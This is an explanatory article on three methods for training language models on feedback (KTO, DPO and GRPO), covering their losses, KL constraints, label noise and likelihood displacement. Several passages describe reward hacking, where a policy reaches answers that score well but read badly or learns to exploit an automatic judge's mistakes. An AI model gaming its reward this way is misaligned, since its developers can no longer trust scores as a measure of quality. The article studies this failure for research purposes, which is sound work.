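# KTO, DPO and GRPO: how three methods align language models, and which suits noisy feedback

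## What problem do KTO, DPO and GRPO solve?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are methods for training a large language model on judgements of its answers. Developers use them late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, safer or more often correct. All three simplify an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by removing parts of it. They accept different kinds of judgement, which matters a good deal because the judgements are usually unreliable.

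### From predicting text to answering well

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

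Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and y₁, y₂, y₃ are its tokens. π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the policy produces it with probability 0.36. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are tiny, so in practice the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. KTO, DPO and GRPO all raise the log probability of some answers and lower that of others.

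A model first learns its probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This makes it good at continuing a document, which is a different skill from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives the name and then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

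The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the next-token training on the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method most later work follows. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format well, but it only raises the probability of each token in the written answers. It gives developers no way to mark an answer as bad, or as worse than another. It also requires people who can write good answers, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that it is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write one.

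So developers add a round of training on judgements. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model in about 73% of comparisons. Labelers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly, so the model probably hadn't just learned a few people's tastes.

### The classical pipeline

RLHF starts from an SFT model and human comparisons of answers. Labelers rank several answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each with one answer marked as preferred. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers four to nine answers at a time, across 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs and takes less work than judging each pair separately.

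To turn pairs into scores, the pipeline relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x,y), and that the chance of the preferred answer y_w beating the rejected answer y_l depends only on the gap between their scores:

p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The model also assumes that one scale fits everybody and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences violate both assumptions.

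The developers then train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the collected pairs. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by 2 points contributes a loss of 0.13, while the same pair in the wrong order contributes 2.13. Pairs where the label disagrees with the current scores therefore have the most influence on training, even when the label is wrong.

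Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. In a cross-validation test, the models predicted the choices of the labelers behind their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

In the last step, the policy trains against the reward model, traditionally with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the answer's tokens more or less likely. A cap called clipping removes the incentive to change their probabilities very far in one update. The direction of the change depends on the advantage, which is how much better the answer scored than expected. The expected score comes from a critic, a second network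 trained to predict the reward. If the critic predicts 0.5 and the answer scores 0.7, the advantage is positive and the answer becomes more likely. If the prompt is easy and the critic predicts 0.9, the same score of 0.7 makes the answer less likely.

The critic takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes it as typically about the size of the policy. The critic is also awkward to train because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

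PPO does not maximise the reward alone. The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before this training, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units of nats. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. If the policy becomes 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain answer, the log ratio is about 3 nats, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.3 points. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

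The main reason to penalise a model for changing during training is that the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Rafailov and colleagues stress that it is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy will eventually reach answers that score well but read badly, a failure known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. The penalty also preserves variety. Raheja and Pochhi show that without it, the best possible policy under the objective would put all its probability on the single top-scoring answer to each prompt. The penalty offers only partial protection, because it limits how far a wrong score can lead the policy but does not correct the score.

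RLHF therefore involves four large networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and critic. The policy must also generate new text throughout training. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) describes RLHF as often slow, largely because of this generation, and quite unstable in practice.

### What each method removes

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes the need for a separate reward model and for sampling during training. It uses a mathematical identity to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities relative to those of the reference model. Training then minimizes a classification loss on a stored set of preference pairs.

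KTO also removes the need for preference pairs. Each training example is one answer labelled desirable or undesirable. The shape of its loss function comes from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels are more abundant than preference pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect.

GRPO removes only the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments), and the group's average score replaces the critic's estimate as the baseline.

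GRPO still needs a way to score answers. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model. Many later projects instead use a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct and returns a reward, usually 0 or 1. Lambert traces the spread of this practice, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to Tülu 3 in 2024 and then to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These projects can do without a reward model because they train on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and PPO could also do without one on those tasks. Because GRPO can use either kind of scorer, Raheja and Pochhi's classification of it as a Bradley-Terry method fits only when the scorer is a reward model trained on preference pairs.

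| Method | Input | Models needed in training | Usual regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Prompts, plus a score for each new answer | Policy, reference model, reward model, critic | Online |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Policy, reference model | Offline |
| KTO | Single answers with binary labels | Policy, reference model | Offline |
| GRPO | Prompts, plus a score for each new answer | Policy, reference model, and a reward model or verifier | Online |

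Developers can use more than one method. Lambert summarises the Tülu 3 recipe as SFT on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

### Offline and online training

Offline training uses answers collected beforehand, while online training uses answers generated by the current policy and scored during training. In semi-online training, a periodically refreshed copy of the policy writes a new batch of answers, a judge labels them, and training continues on that batch. Iterative DPO, for example, alternates between generating new pairs and running DPO on them.

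Offline training is simpler, and a person can label the whole dataset once, at their own pace. But the policy changes during training while the dataset does not, so stored answers that resemble the policy's own at the start may not resemble them later. Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result that, to be sure of reaching the best policy, offline methods such as DPO need data that covers the answers of every policy they might consider, whereas online methods need coverage only for the best one. Intuitively, if the dataset contains no good answer to a prompt, nothing in the loss points directly towards one, but a policy that keeps generating answers may find one by chance.

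The drawback of online training is that it needs a judge at every step, and with thousands of answers an hour, that judge must in practice be automatic. The policy is then repeatedly exposed to the judge's mistakes and can learn to exploit them.

The table gives the "usual regime" because the loss does not determine where the answers come from. For instance, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a simplified PPO on stored answers with made-up rewards of +1 and −1. A comparison of ordinary DPO with ordinary GRPO therefore changes at least two things, the loss and the source of the answers, and either could cause a difference in results.

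### Three kinds of noise

Label noise is any gap between the feedback and the judgement it is meant to record. The word covers at least three different problems.

The simplest kind of noise is a random flip, which happens when a labeler misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formal version, in which each label is reversed with the same probability ε, and puts ε between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation. Suppose people truly prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and ε is 0.2. The share of labels favoring A falls to 74%, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. As long as ε is under one half, random flips shrink the gaps between answers without reversing their order, and collecting more labels will reveal that order.

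People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If 60% of people prefer the long answer and 40% the short one, the Bradley-Terry model gives a score gap of 0.4, just as it would if everyone had the same slight preference for the long answer. Collecting more pairs will not distinguish the two cases. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of tastes in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

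Systematic error pushes labels in a consistent direction. Labelers may mistake longer answers for more helpful ones, or prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) links inconsistent labels to the framing of the prompt and the type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's own state shifts during the work and changes the labels. Automatic judges can also make systematic errors, as when a verifier rejects every correct answer in an unfamiliar format. More data does not fix systematic error, and may well make the policy learn it more thoroughly.

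Telling the three apart in a real dataset is hard. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If random flips were the only cause of disagreement, ε would be about 0.16, well within the usual range. But careful labelers with different tastes could produce the same figure without making any errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a much higher noise rate of 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human preference pairs. According to the same paper, labelers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. A single flip rate for all examples therefore describes such data poorly, and some of that 39% is probably taste rather than error.

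Feedback on tasks with right answers depends less on taste, but it can also be noisy. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset in which trained annotators marked the individual steps of solutions to maths problems. The figure is rough, because its source is a discussion thread on the dataset's code page.

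## How does DPO avoid a reward model, and how firmly does it limit divergence?

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as PPO. PPO approaches the maximum by trial and error, but a formula known before the DPO paper gives the exact policy that maximises the objective for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues invert this formula to get the reward for which a given policy would be best. Fitting that reward to preference pairs therefore trains the policy at the same time.

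### From the objective to the loss

For one prompt x, the objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation without changing which policy is best:

minimise E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies the reference model's probability. The products π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) do not generally sum to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing each by their sum Z(x), the partition function, gives a proper probability distribution:

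π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With β at 0.1, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, Z(x) is 2.79, and the best policy has probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β at 1, the best policy stays much closer to the reference model, at 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

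With a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 answers of exactly 100 tokens. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The log ratio in the first term is the answer's implied reward, which DPO multiplies by β. Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) terms cancel:

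p(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

In the three-answer example with β at 0.1, the scaled implied rewards of C and A are 0.097 and −0.103. Neither equals the answer's true reward, but they differ by 0.2, just as the true rewards do.

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π* and applies the loss that developers use for reward models, the negative log probability of the recorded label:

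L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The policy and the reference model compute every probability in it from the stored answers, so training requires neither a reward model nor generating new text.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality. For any reward function, there is a policy whose scaled implied reward differs from it only by an amount set by the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even where human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, on the important condition that finite rewards minimise the Bradley-Terry loss.

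### What a training step does

The quantity inside σ is the margin. A step of gradient descent on one pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−margin) is the probability assigned to the opposite label under the implied rewards. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore have more influence, as in reward model training. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weight.

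When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. Suppose that later the preferred answer in one pair has a log ratio of +2 and the rejected answer has −3. The preferred answer is then 7.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. At a margin of 3 the weight would be 0.047, and at −0.5 it would be 0.622.

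In PPO's objective, β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence, while in DPO's loss it determines how far apart the two log ratios must be to produce a given margin. If 90% of people prefer one answer to another, the right margin is log 9, or about 2.2. The log ratios must then differ by 22 nats with β at 0.1, but by only 4.4 with β at 0.5. Over answers of several hundred tokens, 22 nats is a small difference per token. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

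### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores were used to form six preference pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

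The researchers trained GPT-J to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not part of this training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

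The dialogue test used Pythia-2.8B and the HH-RLHF preference data. As judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred answers. It performed about as well as sampling 128 answers and choosing the one that a reward model scored highest. The test provided no useful comparison with PPO, because the only PPO-trained model evaluated did no better than its base model. Overall, the experiments showed that DPO could compete with PPO despite being much simpler, but they are weak evidence that it is generally better.

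Only the sentiment test measured divergence alongside a known reward, and it nearly met the conditions that DPO's theory requires. Its preference pairs came from the SFT model that training started from, with several pairs per prompt, so they covered much of what the policy was likely to write.

### Where the constraint holds

Liu and colleagues' survey repeats the usual account that DPO includes the KL constraint implicitly through the reference model, which is true of the ideal solution. A policy that reached the lowest possible loss, with pairs covering every answer and finite rewards behind them, would be the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. However, Raheja and Pochhi note that nothing enforces the constraint during training. PPO samples answers from the current policy and penalises it according to their log ratios. DPO's loss uses only the difference between the log ratios of two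 stored answers. DPO never measures the KL divergence, which would require fresh answers from the policy.

An example adapted from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows how much freedom this leaves. The reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the dataset compares only the first two, so the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. If the best ratio is 3 to 1, a policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same loss as one with 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model, and the second has 0.91. In practice, nearly every answer a language model could give is missing from the dataset, like the third answer here.

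Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' main objection applies even to answers in the data. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can express that probability of 1 only through an infinite reward gap, which remains infinite when divided by any β. The best policy under the objective therefore gives y_l a probability of zero, however large β is. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and never reaches a minimum.

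Real unanimity is rare, but small samples often look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labelers will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). With only one label per pair, every observed preference is 0% or 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because its reward model never fits such labels perfectly. Regularisation keeps the reward gap finite, so the KL penalty can still limit divergence. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

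Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that has a finite target:

L_IPO = (log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the target for the difference between the log ratios is 5 nats. The worked pair above, with +2 and −3, already meets it, so IPO would leave that pair alone while DPO would go on widening the gap. (Later papers often write the target as 1/β, which only rescales β.)

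The evidence in the IPO paper comes from toy problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. When one of two answers always wins and the reference model gives them equal probability, IPO's best policy chooses the winner 62% of the time with β at 1 and 99% with β at 0.1. DPO's best policy chooses it every time, whatever β is. In simulations with three answers, DPO also drove the probability of an answer that never won to zero, even when that answer appeared in only one comparison. This is common in language data, where most answers appear only once.

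This argument concerns where DPO would end up if training continued indefinitely. β guarantees no limit on divergence when labels are one-sided, but how far a real run drifts has to be measured. In the sentiment experiment, a classifier ordered the pairs without any randomness, which should be the worst case, yet DPO still gained reward at low divergence. Presumably the runs stopped long before the margins became extreme, and having to fit all the pairs with one network limited how far each margin could grow.

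### When both answers lose probability

In the worked pair, the log ratios were +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. If they were −10 and −15 instead, the difference would still be 5, so the margin (0.5), the loss (0.474) and the weight on the gradient would not change. But the preferred answer would be about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model, and the rejected answer over 3 million times less likely. IPO's loss would not change either; it is zero in both cases. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the gap between the two answers, not the distance of each from the reference model.

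The probability of preferred answers can fall during successful training, even though each step pushes the preferred answer up. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and several groups had observed it earlier. It can happen because language models compute all their probabilities from shared parameters, so pushing one answer down moves others too. If a model kept a separate adjustable score for every answer, a step on a single pair could only make the preferred answer more likely. In a test with single pairs, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step had a negligible effect on an unrelated answer. It names spillover between answers of similar meaning as a possible cause of displacement.

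DPO's loss depends on log ratios, so making an unlikely rejected answer less likely can reduce the loss more than making a likely preferred answer more likely by the same amount. Lowering the rejected answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the difference between the log ratios by 0.69, while raising the preferred answer's from 0.50 to 0.51 widens it by 0.02. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can therefore keep reducing the loss by lowering the rejected answer's probability, even if the preferred answer's does not rise.

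Razin and colleagues explain where the lost probability goes with the geometry of the model's vocabulary. A language model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own. Take invented vectors in two dimensions, where the first coordinate tracks how negative a word is: "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Training that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the text vector along the difference between them, (−1, 1). For a step of that size, the score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" does not change, so the gap widens as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 2. What "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out in the subtraction, and the remaining direction happens to favour the opposite meaning. (A real step also changes the token vectors, which helps "No" somewhat.)

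Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, using one-token answers that said whether the model agreed with a statement. At its lowest point, the preferred token's probability had fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place. They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

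In a more realistic test, two chat models were trained to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and the pair taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training on a model's own answers therefore does not prevent the problem.

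A theoretical analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody preferred, particularly those that were already likely before DPO began, so the quality of the SFT model matters. The risk is greater for tasks with few correct answers, because most of the answers that could gain probability are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on maths and reasoning.

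Some decline in the likelihood of preferred answers is still to be expected. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) repeats an argument that applies when developers have first run SFT on the preferred answers. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference model, and the average log ratio over such samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Suppose the dataset contains two good answers equally often and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the average log ratio falls from 0 to −0.22, although no probability has gone to a bad answer. In the paper's experiments, output quality at first improved as the likelihood of preferred answers fell, and worsened only after that likelihood had fallen further. Razin and colleagues likewise infer from DPO's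 success at general instruction following that displacement is often harmless there.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation was first a problem with reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the second model. DPO has no separate reward score to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would over-optimise too.

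Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries written by people. As KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose, peaked and then fell. The curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, matched these results well. Gao and colleagues had used the same curve for reward models. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

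Most runs with a small β, which constrains divergence only loosely, performed best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while their divergence kept growing. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly had much relation to the win rate, so a developer has to evaluate generated answers to know when to stop training.

These experiments also give the best measure of what β does in practice. Divergence at the end of training depended clearly on β for all three methods, so β limits drift, but the same value did not always give the same limit. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much more than the larger ones and deteriorated almost at once. IPO kept divergence lower than DPO did, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with it. That supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' prediction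 on real language models, although the experiments used one main task and GPT-4 as the judge.

### Repairs

The most common remedy for displacement is to add an SFT term to DPO's loss. The term is a multiple of −log π(y_w|x), so it grows as the preferred answer becomes less likely. With this term, the pair with log ratios of +2 and −3 no longer has the same loss as the pair with −10 and −15. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, it prevented the drop in refusal rates. DPOP, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty only when the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* argues that DPOP shares DPO's weakness, because training can lower the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely.

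Razin and colleagues had better results from changing the data. Their analysis yields a score for how similar the two answers in a pair look to the model:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the subsets of pairs with the highest scores produced the most displacement, while those with the lowest scores made preferred answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Training with DPO on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more than training on the full data with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset wastes a lot of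 work if people labeled it, but much less if a model generated the pairs.

Filtering acts only on the preference pairs, so DPO still doesn't measure KL divergence during training. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe, keeps DPO's loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples of the policy. This most directly addresses answers outside the data, but it requires the model to generate answers during training again.

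*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a penalty f(t), where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if f is lowest at a ratio of 1 or more. If f is lowest below 1, the policy can reduce the penalty by making an answer less likely than it was. The paper's method, SquaredPO, was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, with less displacement and considerably less over-optimisation. The paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient, and its theory covers the best solution but not the path training takes towards it. The experiments compare SquaredPO only with DPO and one other variant, χPO, so they do not show whether it works better than an SFT term or filtered data.

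## How does KTO build loss aversion into its loss?

KTO learns from one answer at a time, so it can't use DPO's test of whether a preferred answer has gained more probability than the rejected one paired with it. It needs another standard for how far the probability of a good answer should rise or that of a bad one should fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues took that standard from prospect theory, which is best known for loss aversion, the tendency of people to mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning it. KTO's loss can include loss aversion, but the default settings turn it off and the recommended ones give slightly more weight to gains than to losses.

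### The value function for money

Prospect theory assumes that people judge an outcome by how far it lies from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by their total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the value of a change x as:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

When α is below 1, the curve flattens with distance from the reference point, so a second $100 matters less than the first. This makes people cautious about likely gains and willing to gamble to avoid likely losses. When λ is above 1, the curve is steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion.

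Tversky and Kahneman estimated both numbers from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these values, winning $100 is worth 57.5 and losing $100 is worth −129.5. Winning $200 is worth 106, or 1.84 times as much as winning $100. The choices show loss aversion even without curve-fitting, since the median participant would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other 50% was a gain of at least $202.

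The theory also includes a weighting function, which describes how people distort probabilities. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for gains, a 5% chance counts as about 13% and a 95% chance as about 79%. KTO leaves this function out. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that it isn't relevant to language models because people never see a model's full distribution over answers. Two of them nevertheless added it in a follow-up, *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025).

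### From dollars to nats

In KTO, the implied reward r = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) takes the place of money. An answer counts as a gain if its implied reward is above a reference point z₀, and as a loss if it is below. The full loss is the average of this quantity over the dataset:

L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x,y)]

v(x,y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v(x,y) = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the answer is undesirable

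λ_D and λ_U are weights that the developer sets for the two labels, and λ_y is whichever of them applies. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss from going negative and has no effect on training.

KTO replaces the power function with the logistic curve σ because the exponent α made optimisation numerically unstable. The slope of x^0.88 becomes infinite at the reference point, where every example starts because the policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training. The logistic curve is also concave above the reference point and convex below it, but unlike the power function it has a ceiling. Suppose an answer moves from 30 nats above the reference point to 60 nats above it. Its value relative to the reference point grows by 84% under Tversky and Kahneman's function, but by only 10% under the logistic curve with β at 0.1. Tversky and Kahneman describe the curvature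 they measured for gains as slight, so KTO's curve flattens far more than theirs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret β as risk aversion, since a larger β makes the curve flatten sooner. The curve reaches 95% of its maximum at 30 nats with β at 0.1, but at only 6 nats with β at 0.5. In practice, they find β has a similar effect to DPO's β, which controls drift from the reference model. They recommend 0.1 as a default, a smaller value if the model has already been fine-tuned on the same data, and a larger one if the reference model is very good.

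### Where the reference point comes from

DPO measures the preferred answer against one rejected answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. The natural reference point is then the average implied reward over the policy's own answers, which is the KL divergence from the reference model:

z₀ = KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

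The KTO paper's intuition is that a policy could make a good answer more likely in a crude way that also changes much else, such as by adopting the answer's general style everywhere. The KL divergence would then rise along with the answer's reward, so r − z₀ would hardly increase. To increase it further, the policy has to learn what distinguishes the good answer.

To avoid sampling from the policy, KTO uses a cheaper estimate. Training software processes examples in small groups called microbatches, and KTO matches each prompt in a microbatch with the answer that belongs to the next prompt. The estimate is the average log ratio of these mismatched answers, or zero if the average is negative:

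ẑ₀ = max(0, (1/m) · Σ log(π(y_j|x_i)/π_ref(y_j|x_i))), where y_j is the answer to the next prompt and m is the number of examples

If four mismatched log ratios are 1.2, −0.4, 2.0 and 1.2, their average is 1.0, so ẑ₀ is 1.0. If they are 0.8, −1.5, 0.4 and −0.9, their average is −0.3, so ẑ₀ is set to 0. The estimate needs at least two examples per microbatch and an extra pass through the models, but the models don't have to generate new text. KTO doesn't use the correctly matched answers because people have often chosen them as especially good or bad examples, so their log ratios tend to be unusually large.

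KTO's estimate of the KL divergence is biased because it pairs prompts with answers to other prompts, and an answer about tax law is not a plausible sample from the policy when the question is about pasta. A true KL divergence can never be negative, but this average can, so KTO clamps it at zero, which makes the estimate steadier but pushes it upwards. The policy may also learn to make bad answers less likely whatever the prompt, which can push the estimate downwards. All the prompts in a microbatch share one value, although the definition gives each prompt its own. Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people overweight the answers they have judged recently. That is a reasonable excuse for some bias, but nobody has checked whether the two biases are similar.

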